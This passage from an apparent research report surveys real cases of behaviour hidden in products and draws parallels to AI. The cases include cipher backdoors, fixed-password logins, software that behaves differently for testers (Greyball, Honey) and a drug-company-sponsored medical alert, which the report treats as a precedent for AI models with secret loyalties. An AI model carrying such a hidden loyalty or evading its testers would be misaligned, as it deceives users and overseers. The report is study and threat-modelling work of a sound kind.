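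Switzerland's foreign intelligence service had known about Crypto AG's owners and its weak machines since autumn 1993, and was working on reading the machines' messages itself. But it told the police that it had no indication of foreign services behind the company. In December 1995 the *Baltimore Sun* reported that the NSA had influenced the machines, citing minutes of a 1975 meeting. Crypto AG's chief executive called the allegations "pure invention".

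The BND sold its shares to the CIA in 1994, partly because the Bühler affair had made the German government nervous. Crypto AG was broken up in 2018. In February 2020, the *Washington Post* and the broadcasters ZDF and SRF revealed the operation. According to the National Security Archive, they had obtained a 96-page CIA history and an oral history by German intelligence officers. GPDel had no doubt that the CIA document was authentic, although it found errors in details about Switzerland. The US government declined to comment, but Swissinfo reports that Bernd Schmidbauer, a former minister in the German chancellery, confirmed the operation in full.

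Crypto AG was probably not unusual among makers of cipher machines, a small industry in which honest products may have been the exception. Drawing on unreleased CIA and BND documents, Crypto Museum lists another Swiss firm, Omnisec, and one further company as owned by intelligence services, 14 more as "under control", including Philips and Siemens, and only two as independent. It isn't always clear what control meant in practice. But according to a 2007 Swiss defence ministry fact sheet cited by GPDel, many manufacturers deliberately weakened devices for certain customers, and the United States and some of its allies were behind the practice.

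### Dual_EC, RSA and Juniper

By the 2000s most encryption was software that followed public standards, so controlling one manufacturer no longer gave an agency access to much of the world's traffic. But a weakness in a standard could affect every company that adopted it.

Encryption software needs random numbers to create keys, and an eavesdropper who can predict the numbers can work out the keys. Dual_EC is a method for generating these numbers. According to *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (2023), the NSA pushed NIST, the US standards agency, to include Dual_EC in a standard at the start of the century, and researchers doubted its soundness by 2005.

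In 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, both at Microsoft, explained the main danger of Dual_EC, which relies on two fixed points on a mathematical curve. Whoever chose the points could have kept a secret number that relates them and used it to predict all later output from a small sample. Shumow and Ferguson showed that this number could exist and that outsiders had no practical way to check, but they did not accuse anyone of having it.

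Documents that the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 suggested that the agency had chosen the points used in Dual_EC. According to *A kilobit hidden SNFS discrete logarithm computation* (2016), NIST withdrew its recommendation and acknowledged that the standard had not described where the points came from. By then the security company RSA had made Dual_EC the default in BSAFE, a toolkit that other companies built into their products. In December 2013 Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million to do so. RSA and NIST both denied knowing of any backdoor.

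Nobody could have an innocent reason for knowing Dual_EC's secret number, so Schneier and colleagues give it a low rating for deniability. However, nobody has publicly proved that the NSA knows the number. The case for a planted backdoor is strong but circumstantial: the agency promoted an inferior method, leaked documents suggest the agency wrote it, and RSA reportedly received money to use it. The evidence that RSA knew of any backdoor is much weaker.

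Juniper Networks used Dual_EC in ScreenOS, the operating system of its NetScreen firewalls, which companies and governments use. Juniper had generated its own curve point instead of using the one in the standard. It said that a second generator processed the output, which would have prevented anyone from exploiting the weakness. Outside researchers later found that a programming error made the software skip this step.

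On 17 December 2015, Juniper's chief information officer, Worrall, disclosed in *Important Juniper Security Announcement* that an internal code review had found "unauthorized code" in ScreenOS. *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident* (Maskiewicz) distinguishes two weaknesses. One was a conventional backdoor in the password check for remote login, which gave an intruder administrative control. The other was a different curve point in Dual_EC, which allowed someone who recorded encrypted traffic to read it. Whoever made this second change needed to replace only a few constants, because everything else the attack required was already in the code.

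*Verified Correctness and Security of mbedTLS HMAC-DRBG* (2017) dates the misuse to 2012–2015. According to CERT/CC (2015), Juniper said it knew of no malicious exploitation, but this is weak reassurance because an eavesdropper can decrypt recorded traffic without accessing the firewall. Bloomberg reported in 2021 that Juniper had adopted Dual_EC because the US Defense Department insisted, and that hackers linked to China had changed the point. Juniper has never publicly named the intruder.

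The altered code counts as outside tampering or the work of an unknown author. Juniper's decision to use Dual_EC is a separate matter, and the motive for it remains unclear. Dual_EC's high rating for exclusiveness also needs a qualification, because even if its designer kept the secret number safe, someone else could break in and install a point with a secret number of their own.

### Ciphers weakened for export

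Some encryption was weak because the law required it. In the 1990s the United States generally allowed companies to export only products with 40-bit keys. Lotus Notes, an office and e-mail program, used 64-bit keys abroad but attached 24 bits of each key to the message, encrypted so that only the NSA could read them. This left the NSA with 40 bits to guess, compared with 64 for everyone else.

Lotus described the scheme in its technical documentation and even advertised it as an advantage over ordinary 40-bit products. Schneier and colleagues therefore hesitate to call it surreptitious, though many users may never have heard of it. Sweden alone reportedly had 400,000 to 500,000 users. The scheme is an early example of behaviour that a company disclosed but users could not see.

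In 1998, experts at the European standards body ETSI designed GEA-1, a cipher that protected mobile internet traffic on second-generation phones, and kept its details confidential. Its weakness went publicly unnoticed until 2021, when the cryptographer Christof Beierle and colleagues obtained the algorithm and found that its 64-bit key gave only about 40 bits of protection. They tested a million randomly generated variants of the design, and none came close to being as weak, so they concluded that the weakness was deliberate. ETSI then acknowledged that it had limited the cipher's strength to comply with export rules.

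The weakness in the TEA1 cipher took even longer to find. TEA1 is part of TETRA, a radio standard that ETSI published in 1995 and that police forces, ports and electricity companies use in many countries. In July 2023 the Dutch security firm Midnight Blue reported that the algorithm reduces its nominally 80-bit key to 32 bits, so an ordinary laptop can try every possible key in about a minute. The algorithm was secret, and the researchers had to extract it from a radio.

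ETSI rejected the word "backdoor" and again pointed to export controls. Those controls explain why the cipher had to be weak, but not why its stated key was more than twice as long as its effective one. Lotus worked under similar restrictions and told its customers about the weakness. At least some insiders knew long before 2023 that TEA1 was weak. According to a leaked US diplomatic cable from 2006, a company hoping to sell TETRA radios to Iran reassured American officials that the encryption was below 40 bits.

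In August 2025 Midnight Blue reported a related problem in a layer of encryption that some TETRA users had bought for extra protection. One version reduced a 128-bit key to 56 bits, and the researchers doubted that all buyers knew this.

### Maintenance accounts and fixed passwords

Undocumented logins are far more common in the public record than weakened ciphers, and manufacturers usually have an ordinary explanation for them. The Taiwanese manufacturer Zyxel offered one of the more convincing explanations. In December 2020, Niels Teusink of the Dutch firm EYE reported that Zyxel firewalls contained an administrator account with a fixed password, which the owner could not see or change. More than 100,000 devices were reachable from the internet. Zyxel said the account delivered automatic updates to wireless access points connected to the firewall. That task was real, but it did not require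 full administrative powers.

In January 2016, a few weeks after Juniper's announcement, a public disclosure showed that older versions of firewall software from Fortinet, an American competitor, accepted an undocumented remote login. Fortinet called this a "management authentication issue" and denied that it was a backdoor, saying the login let its central management product connect to the firewalls. It had removed the function from its main firewall software in 2014, but a review after the disclosure found it in several other products.

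The American company Barracuda Networks kept hidden accounts on its security appliances so that its support staff could log in. The Austrian consultancy SEC Consult disclosed the accounts in January 2013. Barracuda had allowed logins only from certain ranges of internet addresses, but some of those addresses belonged to other organisations.

An innocent explanation is least plausible for routers that the Taiwanese contract manufacturer Sercomm built for other brands. At the end of 2013, the French researcher Eloi Vanderbeken found an undocumented service in his Linksys router that gave full control of the device. Other owners found it in Netgear and Cisco products, and Sercomm had made many of the affected models. Cisco described the service as a leftover from testing.

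Manufacturers released updates, but in April 2014 Vanderbeken examined one for a Netgear router and found that the service was still there. It now started only when the router received a particular network message. Someone who knew the access had become public had written new code to keep it and make it harder to find, so this was not a case of forgetting to delete a test tool. The purpose is still unknown, and could have been as ordinary as letting technicians repair routers remotely.

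From outside, a backdoor added for convenience looks like one added for malice because both use the same code. A fixed password works for anyone who knows it, whether a support engineer or a spy. A developer with either motive also has a reason to leave the password out of the manual, since publishing it would help intruders get in.

The trade-off that Schneier and colleagues describe helps a little in telling sabotage from convenience. A fixed password is deniable and takes only one engineer to add, but anyone who extracts it from the software can use it. An agency that wanted exclusive access would be unwise to rely on it, whereas a support department in a hurry might not care. Convenience is therefore the better guess in most cases, but this doesn't rule out a saboteur who cares more about deniability than about keeping others out.

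The maker's response to the discovery is more useful evidence. Zyxel could name a working function that used the account. Sercomm's customers received an update that hid the access instead of removing it, which is much harder to explain as an oversight.

### Accusations against Chinese manufacturers

Several prominent accusations concern Chinese companies, but none has reached the standard of proof in the Crypto AG case, so they shouldn't be counted as established cases. They may still be true, as the accusations against Crypto AG were in 1995, when the Swiss police had too little evidence to open a criminal case.

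Huawei, one of the world's largest makers of telephone network equipment, has faced suspicion the longest. In 2012 the intelligence committee of the US House of Representatives advised American companies not to buy from it, but the committee's public report documented no planted backdoor. Bloomberg reported in 2019 that Vodafone had found hidden backdoors in Huawei equipment in Italy about a decade earlier. Vodafone replied that the main finding was Telnet, an old remote-login service that many manufacturers use for diagnostics, and that it could not be reached from the internet. Vodafone had asked Huawei to remove Telnet from home routers, and tests still found problems after Huawei said it had fixed them.

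The facts in the Vodafone case therefore resemble those in the maintenance accounts above. People inferred that Huawei kept the access for espionage because the company is Chinese and Chinese law can require companies to assist the intelligence services. In February 2020 US officials told the *Wall Street Journal* that Huawei could secretly enter mobile networks through interfaces meant for police wiretaps. Huawei denied it, and the officials published no technical evidence. Britain's inspection centre for Huawei code found serious engineering faults, which the British authorities did not attribute to Chinese state interference.

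On 30 January 2025 the US government's cybersecurity agency warned that the CMS8000 patient monitor, made by the Chinese medical equipment company Contec, contained a backdoor. The monitors tried to contact a fixed internet address belonging to a university, sent patient data there without encryption, and could fetch files from it that overwrote their own software. The agency argued that this could not be a normal update function, because the device neither checked the files nor recorded their version. Contec supplied revised software, but the agency found the function still in it.

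Within days, the security company Claroty argued that the connection was dangerous but more likely the result of bad design than a hidden backdoor. The product's manual listed the same address and told hospitals to assign it to their own central monitoring computer. Contec had apparently chosen a public internet address where it should have used a private one, so the monitor might send data to a stranger if a hospital did not follow the manual. Claroty's explanation is better, since a saboteur would be unlikely to print the destination in the manual. Both sides agreed on what the device did and that hospitals should block the connection.

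Much less is public about the communication devices reportedly found in solar equipment. In May 2025 Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that US experts had found undocumented communication devices in some Chinese inverters, which convert current from solar panels for use on the grid. One of the two said batteries from several Chinese suppliers also contained such devices, including cellular radios. The fear is that someone could use them to bypass a utility's firewalls and switch off equipment remotely. Reuters named no manufacturer and could not establish how many devices the experts had examined. The Chinese embassy in Washington objected to what it called a smear of China's infrastructure achievements.

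The US Federal Highway Administration also warned that August about undocumented radios in foreign-made inverters and battery controllers, which power equipment such as road signs and traffic cameras. The warning shows that officials took the matter seriously, but it may be based on the same inspections. An undocumented radio could be a means of sabotage, or it could be a standard part that the manufacturer fits to every circuit board and activates only for customers who pay for remote monitoring. To tell which, outsiders would need to know the model numbers, whether the radios were switched on, and what they contacted.

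## What has been hidden in consumer and business software?

Consumer software is much easier to examine than a solar inverter, because anyone can install a copy and watch what it does. So in several cases the evidence is stronger than anything published about Chinese network equipment, and some of it comes from guilty pleas and internal e-mails. Those deceived are also more varied, and include laptop owners, city inspectors, doctors, a regional railway and people who played certain American lotteries.

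### Hidden from the owner of the device

In 2005 Sony BMG, then one of the world's largest record companies, sold music CDs that installed copy-protection software when a customer played them on a Windows computer. The software, licensed from the British firm First 4 Internet, limited how many copies the customer could make. It hid itself using the methods of a *rootkit*, a program that alters the operating system so that certain files no longer appear in any listing. Sony BMG disclosed in the licence that the CD would install a small program, but not that the program would hide itself.

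Sony BMG wanted to stop copying, but its rootkit also made customers' computers less secure, because virus writers could use it to hide their own files. Some did so within two weeks of its discovery. Mark Russinovich, a Windows specialist, had noticed the rootkit while testing a detection tool on his own computer and published his analysis on 31 October 2005. A Sony BMG executive responded on the radio that most people did not know what a rootkit was, so they had no reason to care. The company recalled the discs in November, after customers had bought about two million. In 2007 it settled with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, and agreed to pay up to $150 to each customer whose computer was damaged.

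Lenovo's case resembles Sony BMG's. In 2014 Lenovo began selling laptops with an advertising program from the company Superfish already installed. The program added shopping offers to the web pages the owner visited. On encrypted pages, it intercepted the connection between the browser and the website and replaced each site's certificate with its own, so the browser still displayed the usual sign of a secure connection. Every laptop used the same secret key, which researchers extracted soon after the problem became widely known in February 2015. Anyone with the key could impersonate a bank to a Lenovo owner on the same wireless network.

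According to the FTC, Lenovo sold about 750,000 of these laptops in the United States. The FTC accused Lenovo of failing to tell customers how the program worked and failing to check its security. Lenovo settled with the agency and 32 states in 2017 for $3.5 million without admitting wrongdoing. Lenovo chose to install the advertising program, but nobody has shown that it wanted the security hole, which came from a component Superfish had bought from another supplier.

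Vlummens, Girish and colleagues (2026) found in *Bridges to Self* that Meta and the Russian internet company Yandex had secretly passed data between websites and their own apps on Android phones. Phones keep websites and apps apart, so a company that tracks people across the web does not automatically learn who they are. Each company supplies a tracking script that millions of website owners embed in their pages. When someone opened such a page, the script contacted the company's apps on the same phone, such as Facebook and Instagram, and the company could then link the visit to a known person or device. Clearing cookies, browsing in private mode or using a VPN did not prevent this.

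The researchers visited the 100,000 most popular websites while imitating an Android phone. Meta's script tried to reach an app on about 17,200 sites when the visitor appeared to be in the United States, and on about 15,700 when the visitor appeared to be in the European Union. Yandex's script did so on about 1,300. On more than three-quarters of each company's affected sites, the script did this before the visitor had accepted any cookies.

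Many website owners didn't know either. In September 2024, web developers asked on Meta's own forum about mysterious connections and got no answer. The clearest sign that Meta acted deliberately is that its script switched to a related technique within weeks of Chrome engineers announcing, in May 2025, that they would block the original one. Yandex's apps waited about three days before they began to listen for its script. The delay may have had another purpose, but it made discovery less likely because automated app tests usually last minutes or hours.

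Yandex had used the method since February 2017 and Meta since September 2024. Both stopped on 3 June 2025, the day the researchers published their findings. Meta said it had paused the feature while it talked to Google about a possible misunderstanding of Google's policies. According to *New Way to Covertly Track Android Users* (Schneier, 2025), Google said it was investigating. Browser makers have since begun to require websites to get the user's permission before making this kind of connection.

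### Different behaviour for inspectors

Uber used its Greyball tool to identify the people testing its service, whereas Volkswagen's software detected the test itself. When Uber started operating in cities that had not authorised it, officials ordered rides to catch and fine the drivers. Uber employees tagged accounts that probably belonged to officials, using clues such as where a person opened the app and which card they paid with. A tagged user saw imaginary cars on the map or no cars at all.

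The *New York Times* exposed Greyball in March 2017, using documents and interviews with current and former employees. It reported that Uber's legal team had approved the tool and that at least 50 people in the company knew about it. Uber first said Greyball protected drivers from violent customers, competitors and officials' "stings", but within a week it banned employees from using the tool against regulators. Portland's transport authority later found that in December 2014 Uber had tagged 17 accounts there, 16 of them belonging to officials, and refused 29 of their ride requests. The US Justice Department opened a criminal inquiry, but no charges became public.

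Greyball had legitimate uses, which makes it harder to classify than a routine that detects an emissions test. The evidence for deception is that Uber also used it to keep city inspectors from getting cars. This left riders no worse off, but it kept the city from enforcing its rules.

A more recent case is Honey, a browser extension that searches for discount codes while its user shops online. It makes money from *affiliate marketing*, in which a shop pays a commission to whoever supplied the last link the customer clicked before buying. Because an extension is still running at checkout, it can nearly always supply that link. The networks that run these schemes therefore require extensions to "stand down", meaning not to show their own links if the customer came through someone else's.

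In December 2024 the YouTuber MegaLag accused Honey, a browser extension that finds coupons, of diverting commissions from other creators. A year later he and Edelman (2025), in *Honey's Dieselgate*, reported that Honey obeyed the stand-down rule, which bars an extension from claiming a commission when someone else referred the shopper, if the user might be a tester, and otherwise broke it. Signs of a tester included a new account, a small balance of reward points and a login to tools that only people in the industry use.

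Edelman studied the extension's code and the settings it received from Honey's servers, and compared them with how it behaved. In one pair of tests, he changed only the number of reward points the account appeared to have. Honey stood down when the balance was low and showed its link when it was high, and he got the same result on several days and with several shops. When he then logged in to an industry tool, Honey stood down again. A shopping extension might conceivably have a commercial reason to treat its best customers differently, but, as Edelman argues, it is much harder to explain a check for industry logins except as a way to avoid being caught.

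He is chief scientist at VPT, a company that sells this kind of monitoring, so he is not a neutral observer. But he published his method and the relevant code, so others can repeat the work. PayPal, which completed its purchase of Honey in January 2020, also has not denied that the code existed. It told the trade publication Hello Partner in January 2026 that the code predated the purchase, seemed to affect under 0.1 per cent of Honey's traffic and no longer had any effect.

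The age of the code is a weak defence because someone kept adjusting it. Edelman's *In Reply to Honey's Response* points out that in June 2022 the extension broke the rule at shops in the Rakuten network once a user had only 501 points, worth about $5, and required no minimum balance at other shops. By 2025 the requirement at most shops was 65,000 points, or about $650. The low traffic figure may be accurate for late 2025, when few customers would have had that many points, but it would then be weak evidence about earlier years.

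Honey made an exception for eBay, where its code always obeyed the rule, whatever the settings. In 2008 eBay had pursued two of its largest affiliates for fraud, and both later went to prison.

Edelman's *Honey Hiding from Testers* reports that Honey switched off the selective behaviour in January 2026 without announcing it. Two affiliate networks acted against the extension: Impact suspended it and Rakuten expelled it, though Rakuten's motives may have been mixed because it has a competing extension. PPC Land reported that the expulsion cut Honey off from about 2,000 retailers. Honey has offered a third network, Awin, access to the relevant source code and advance notice of important changes, according to SBC News (2026). Rakuten has released a free tool to help extensions comply, which Hello Partner described in *Rakuten's Stand Down SDK, Attribution and Transparency*.

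The creators' lawsuit against PayPal has not reached a verdict. Judge Beth Labson Freeman dismissed an early version in November 2025 because the creators had not shown that their contracts entitled them to the commissions (Bloomberg Government, *PayPal’s Honey Sheds Influencers’ Affiliate Link Hijacking Suit*, 2025). In June 2026 the court allowed an amended version to proceed because it found the unfair competition claim plausible (Mealey's, *Judge Refuses To Dismiss Class Suit Accusing PayPal Of ‘Stealing’ Commissions*, 2026). When deciding whether to dismiss a suit, a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true, so the ruling does not confirm them.

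The same court permanently dismissed a separate suit by British users of Honey that month (Bloomberg Law, *Honey Browser Extension Defeats Consumer Discount Deception Suit*, 2026), and they have appealed (MediaPost, *PayPal's Honey Users Want Appeals Court To Revive Lawsuit*, 2026).

Other extensions may do something similar. Edelman's *Affiliated “Close” Clicks and Traffic Laundering from CNET Shopping and PriceBlink* describes an extension whose operator can switch off questionable behaviour for particular users. That would hinder a tester, but such settings are ordinary in commercial software, so the setting is much weaker evidence of intent than Honey's check for industry logins.

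### Medical advice with a hidden sponsor

Practice Fusion, a San Francisco company, gave doctors free software for keeping patients' records and earned part of its income from drug companies. The software displayed *clinical decision support* alerts, which suggest tests or treatments to a doctor during a patient's visit. In 2016 an opioid maker paid Practice Fusion nearly $1 million for an alert about pain. Practice Fusion admitted the scheme in the Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* (2020), which calls the sponsor "Pharma Co. X". The U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Vermont later identified the sponsor as Purdue Pharma, the maker of OxyContin, in *Purdue Pharma L.P. Pleads Guilty To Federal Felonies*.

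When Purdue and Practice Fusion began talking in 2013, they discussed an alert to help doctors find out whether a patient had a history of substance abuse, but did not pursue it. By March 2015 Purdue was worried that doctors were prescribing lower doses, and Practice Fusion offered to influence them. It calculated that an alert about pain would bring Purdue some 2,800 additional patients and between $8.5 million and $11.3 million in sales. A manager told colleagues to leave the expected return out of the written proposal and explain it in person.

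Under the March 2016 contract, the project was to follow medical guidelines and not encourage the use of any particular Purdue product. Meanwhile, Purdue's marketing staff were editing the draft alert, and they asked for its treatment options to include extended-release opioids, the long-acting and highly addictive kind that Purdue sold. Practice Fusion's chief medical officer, who had no experience treating pain or prescribing these drugs, approved the change.

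The finished alert asked doctors to record how much pain a patient was in. If the scores were high enough or the pain was chronic, it prompted them to draw up a treatment plan and offered a menu of options. The menu presented opioids, including extended-release ones, as equal alternatives to physiotherapy and ordinary painkillers. Accepted practice was to reserve extended-release opioids for severe pain that other treatments could not control. New guidelines from the US public health agency, the CDC, also told doctors to start with short-acting opioids if they used opioids at all. The alert's designers had read these guidelines but did not follow them.

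The alert ran from July 2016 until spring 2019 and appeared about 230 million times. Doctors who saw it prescribed extended-release opioids at a higher rate than doctors who did not. This comparison can't establish how much of the difference the alert caused, because the alert appeared most often to doctors whose patients were in pain. Practice Fusion nevertheless accepted that the alert had led to additional prescriptions of Purdue's drugs. Its own analysis, discussed at a meeting in December 2016, found that patients on extended-release opioids were less likely to report an improvement than patients on any other treatment it examined. A Purdue lawyer at the meeting expressed reservations and considered pausing the programme, but it continued for more than two years.

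Federal prosecutors in Vermont uncovered the scheme while investigating Practice Fusion. Doctors saw the alert constantly, but none of them exposed the scheme, and the menu didn't show who had paid for the alert. According to the Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2020), the company repeatedly assured prosecutors that it had found nothing troubling. Prosecutors conducted part of the investigation covertly after November 2018, and in spring 2019 they told the company they were ready to bring charges. It was only then that the company cooperated and removed every alert that a drug company had paid for.

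Practice Fusion agreed to pay $145 million in a settlement that also covered allegations, which the company did not admit, about 13 other sponsored alerts, according to the Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*. The government also alleged that Practice Fusion obtained official certification for its software by concealing that some versions lacked a required function for exporting patients' records, and that it later disabled all access to the function.

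In November 2020, Purdue pleaded guilty to crimes that included conspiring with Practice Fusion. Steven Mack, a former Practice Fusion sales executive and a main contact between the two companies, admitted in March 2021 that he had deleted hundreds of files to obstruct the investigation. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Vermont described him as the first individual it had prosecuted over the affair (*Former Practice Fusion Sales Executive Pleads Guilty To Obstructing Government Investigations*).

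Allscripts, which bought Practice Fusion in 2018, replied that the conduct predated its purchase (Medical Xpress, 2020). The deal with Purdue did, but the alert stayed in use for about a year afterwards. PayPal's defence of Honey has the same weakness. A company may not know what is in the software it acquires, but the harm continues until someone inspects that software.

Practice Fusion is the closest precedent among commercial products for a secret loyalty. In the terms that Kwon and colleagues use for AI models, Purdue was the principal. Someone had deliberately shaped a trusted source of advice to serve Purdue's interests, and the people relying on it did not know. The Vermont prosecutors noted that doctors received the alerts as "objective medical guidance". Unlike Volkswagen's engine software, which directly changed the car's emissions, Practice Fusion's alert had an effect only if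 a doctor acted on it, believing that the decision was her own. A single alert would hardly have aroused suspicion, since opioids are a real treatment for pain and the menu included reasonable alternatives. The influence came from repeating a small bias in millions of consultations.

The comparison has limits. Practice Fusion's software had no representation of Purdue or its interests, and it could not adjust its advice to a doctor who seemed easy to persuade. People at the two companies worked out beforehand how to serve Purdue's interests and influence doctors, and they put the result into a fixed menu that anyone could compare with the medical guidelines. They also left e-mails and a contract that proved their intent. A language model writes a new answer each time, so an investigator would have no single menu to check. Bloomberg Law's *Opioid Case Spotlights Use of AI for Health-Care Fraud*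 (2020) connected the affair to AI in medical decisions within days of the settlement.

### Trains that would not start

Manufacturers often restrict what customers can do with a product, and many do it openly. The GNU Project's *Proprietary Back Doors*, a list by campaigners for free software, includes HP printers that block other companies' ink cartridges, a feature HP calls "dynamic security". The Polish train maker Newag is accused of secretly imposing a restriction.

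In 2022 a regional railway in Lower Silesia sent several Newag trains to an independent workshop, SPS, for a major overhaul. SPS followed the manufacturer's manual, but the trains would not start afterwards. The railway ran short of trains, and SPS hired three members of Dragon Sector, a group of Polish security researchers. The researchers extracted the software from the trains' computers and compared working trains with those that did not work.

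The researchers presented their results in December 2023. Some trains had code that disabled them after they had stood still for a long time, as a train does during an overhaul. Other versions of the code checked whether the train was at one of several workshops belonging to Newag's competitors. The researchers found such locks in most of the roughly 30 trains they examined, including trains from other railways.

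Newag denies putting any such locks into its software, calls the accusations slander by a competitor, and has suggested that someone else tampered with the trains. The researchers were working for SPS, which had an interest in blaming the manufacturer. Even so, Newag's explanation is hard to believe, because an outsider would have had to alter trains belonging to several railways, and the locks would have sent business to Newag. No court has confirmed the researchers' account, so the case should count as disputed.

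Newag sued SPS and the three researchers for copyright infringement and unfair competition, and hearings began in Warsaw in August 2024. The researchers replied that they had read the software but never changed it. Polish prosecutors opened a separate investigation into the locks. By December 2024, no court had decided who wrote the code.

### Lone insiders

Eddie Tipton wrote software that drew winning numbers for several American lotteries. He worked for the Multi-State Lottery Association, which state lotteries own jointly, and later became its director of information security. His program drew numbers randomly on all but three dates a year. On those dates, if certain other conditions also held, code he had included made the numbers predictable. He could then narrow the possible results to a few hundred combinations and buy tickets for them, or have his brother and friends buy them.

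An independent testing laboratory had certified the software. Statistical tests of the numbers could have revealed the problem only if the laboratory had happened to run them under exactly the right conditions. The victims were the lotteries and the honest players, who had no chance of noticing.

Tipton was caught because of a single ticket, which he bought in Iowa in December 2010. It won a jackpot of about $16.5 million, but nobody claimed the prize for almost a year. Lawyers then tried to collect it for a trust in Belize without naming the buyer, which Iowa's rules did not allow. In 2014 investigators released the shop's security video of the purchase, and colleagues recognised Tipton. A jury convicted him of fraud in 2015, although prosecutors had not found any rigged code.

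Investigators later connected Tipton to winning tickets in Colorado, Wisconsin, Kansas and Oklahoma, the earliest from 2005. Wisconsin had kept one of its old machines, and an expert who examined it found the code about ten years after the first known win. Investigators might never have found it if every state had thrown its machines away. Tipton pleaded guilty in 2017 and received a sentence of up to 25 years.

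Davis Lu, a software developer at the power-equipment maker Eaton, sabotaged the company's internal systems after a 2018 reorganisation reduced his responsibilities. By August 2019 he had added code that crashed servers and prevented colleagues from logging in. He had also written a "kill switch" that would lock everyone out if the company disabled his account. When Eaton suspended him that September, thousands of employees around the world lost access.

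Investigators traced the crashes to a program running under Lu's user name on a server he controlled. Prosecutors put the company's losses at hundreds of thousands of dollars, while his lawyers argued they were below $5,000. A jury in Cleveland convicted him in March 2025, and a judge sentenced him to four years in prison that August.

Tipton needed his code to stay unnoticed and kept it working for years, while Lu's code caused so much disruption that people went looking for it almost at once. Insiders who want revenge are therefore probably easier to catch than those who want money, and the known cases are likely to include too few insiders who want money. Lu's case doesn't belong in a count of commercial products, because Eaton never sold the software he sabotaged.

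## Who decides to hide a behaviour, and why?

Tipton and Lu acted alone and against their employers. Most of the other people who hid behaviours in products worked in groups, for the benefit of the company that paid them. In the table below, "unknown" means there is no reliable public account, and "none known" means no penalty has become public.

| Case | Author | Main motive | People who knew | Consequence for the company | Consequence for individuals |
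|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen diesels | managers and engineers, with a supplier | avoiding a costly rule | dozens | about €32 billion | prison and suspended sentences, some under appeal |
| Uber's Greyball | company, with its lawyers' approval | avoiding enforcement | at least 50 | criminal inquiry, no public charges | none known |
| Crypto AG | intelligence services that owned the company | serving a state | unknown, apparently few of the staff | none known | none known for those responsible |
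| TEA1 radio cipher | designers at a standards body | meeting export rules | unknown | none known | none known |
| Sercomm routers | supplier | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| Practice Fusion | managers, paid by Purdue | selling influence | unknown, at two companies | $145 million | one executive pleaded guilty to obstruction |
| Lenovo and Superfish | company and supplier | advertising | unknown | $3.5 million | none known |
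| Meta's tracking script | company | linking data to people | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| Honey | unknown, inside the company | collecting commissions | unknown | lost access to two affiliate networks | none known |
| Sony BMG | company and supplier | preventing copying | unknown | recall and compensation | none known |
| Newag trains (disputed) | manufacturer, which denies it | keeping repair work | unknown | criminal investigation | unknown |
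| Lottery software | lone insider | personal gain | one, perhaps with helpers | unknown | up to 25 years in prison |

Usable figures for how many people knew exist only for Uber and Volkswagen, and both cases suggest that a secret can survive for years even when dozens of people know it. The Volkswagen figure is rough because some of the about 40 employees who deleted files in 2015 may have learned of the software only in the final weeks. Far fewer of the staff at Crypto AG seem to have understood the scheme, since only two of the 21 people Swiss police questioned in 1994 could describe any manipulation. A secret shared by only two or three people is less likely to get out, so such cases are probably under-represented in the table.

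It is often unclear how far up the decision went. Volkswagen maintains in its *Annual Report 2025* that the engine software was developed from 2006 and that its Management Board did not learn of it until the summer of 2015. The American plea agreement is consistent with this, since the supervisors it describes ranked below the board, though one of them was in charge of about 10,000 people. The court in Braunschweig provisionally ended the trial of a former chairman in July 2025, so there is no verdict on what he knew. Volkswagen did accept that its employees had acted within the scope of their jobs and at least partly for the company's benefit, which distinguishes them from an insider like Tipton.

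### Which motives recur

Avoiding a rule that is expensive to follow is the most common motive in the cases with large settlements or guilty pleas. It fits Uber and nearly all the engine makers. However, exhaust is one of the few things about a product that regulators routinely measure and can fine a company for, so companies with this motive may just be caught and punished more often than those with other motives.

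The motive for hiding a behaviour is hard to separate from ordinary competition. Selling diesels in the United States was a strategic goal for Volkswagen, according to the Justice Department. On 5 October 2007, after a contentious meeting, Supervisor C let the project continue although he knew that the cars could pass US emissions tests only with the defeat device. Six weeks later he e-mailed colleagues photographs of himself with California's governor at an event where he had promoted the cars as "green diesel".

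Several companies hid a behaviour because it helped them earn money from someone other than the user. Practice Fusion sold influence, Lenovo's laptops carried advertising, Meta and Yandex collected browsing data, and Honey took commissions.

Developers have repeatedly hidden behaviour in encryption equipment to serve a state, but hardly ever in other products. This service ranges from complying with export rules, as with GEA-1 and TEA1, to working for intelligence services that owned the company, as at Crypto AG.

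Hidden behaviour is rarely meant to lock in customers, probably because manufacturers can often do that openly. The one prominent example, Newag, is disputed. Personal gain is also a rare motive, at least among known cases.

None of these cases is a documented attempt to gain political power. Crypto AG comes closest, because its machines gave the United States and West Germany an advantage over other governments, but the two countries used them to gather intelligence, not to take or keep office. Uber obstructed city officials so its drivers could keep working. Fears about AI models often concern a principal who wants political power. The lack of precedent for that motive in these cases is only weakly reassuring, because a hidden function in a diesel engine or a coupon finder would not help anyone take over a government.

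### How employees come to take part

Volkswagen's engineers objected to the software in 2006, 2007 and 2013, the first time with the support of their immediate superiors. Each time a more senior manager approved it, and the work continued. An engineer who disagreed could then tell himself that someone with the proper authority had made the decision.

The objections also became narrower. In 2006 engineers questioned whether Volkswagen should use a defeat device at all. By 2013, when cars with the original software had been on sale for years, the engineers' specific concern was the steering-wheel check.

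The sociologist Diane Vaughan described a similar drift in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle that broke apart in 1986. Engineers had repeatedly found damage to the seals of the shuttle's booster rockets, and each safe return made the damage seem more acceptable. She called this the "normalization of deviance". The comparison with Volkswagen is limited, because the shuttle engineers believed they were taking an acceptable risk, while Volkswagen's knew the software existed to cheat a test. Normalisation therefore better explains why the protests narrowed than why the cheating began.

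Blake Ashforth and Vikas Anand argue in *The Normalization of Corruption in Organizations* (2003) that corrupt practices last when they become routine, people find excuses for them and newcomers learn to see them as normal. Volkswagen fits this fairly well. Four people ran the brand's engine development in turn between 2005 and 2015, and each approved the software or helped to conceal it. Supervisors B and C made their decisions before the cars had reached customers. When Supervisors A and D took over, the department's cars were already on the road, so stopping would have exposed their colleagues and the company.

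Both works explain misconduct after it has happened. They don't show how often employees refuse and the project is dropped, because such cases leave almost no public trace.

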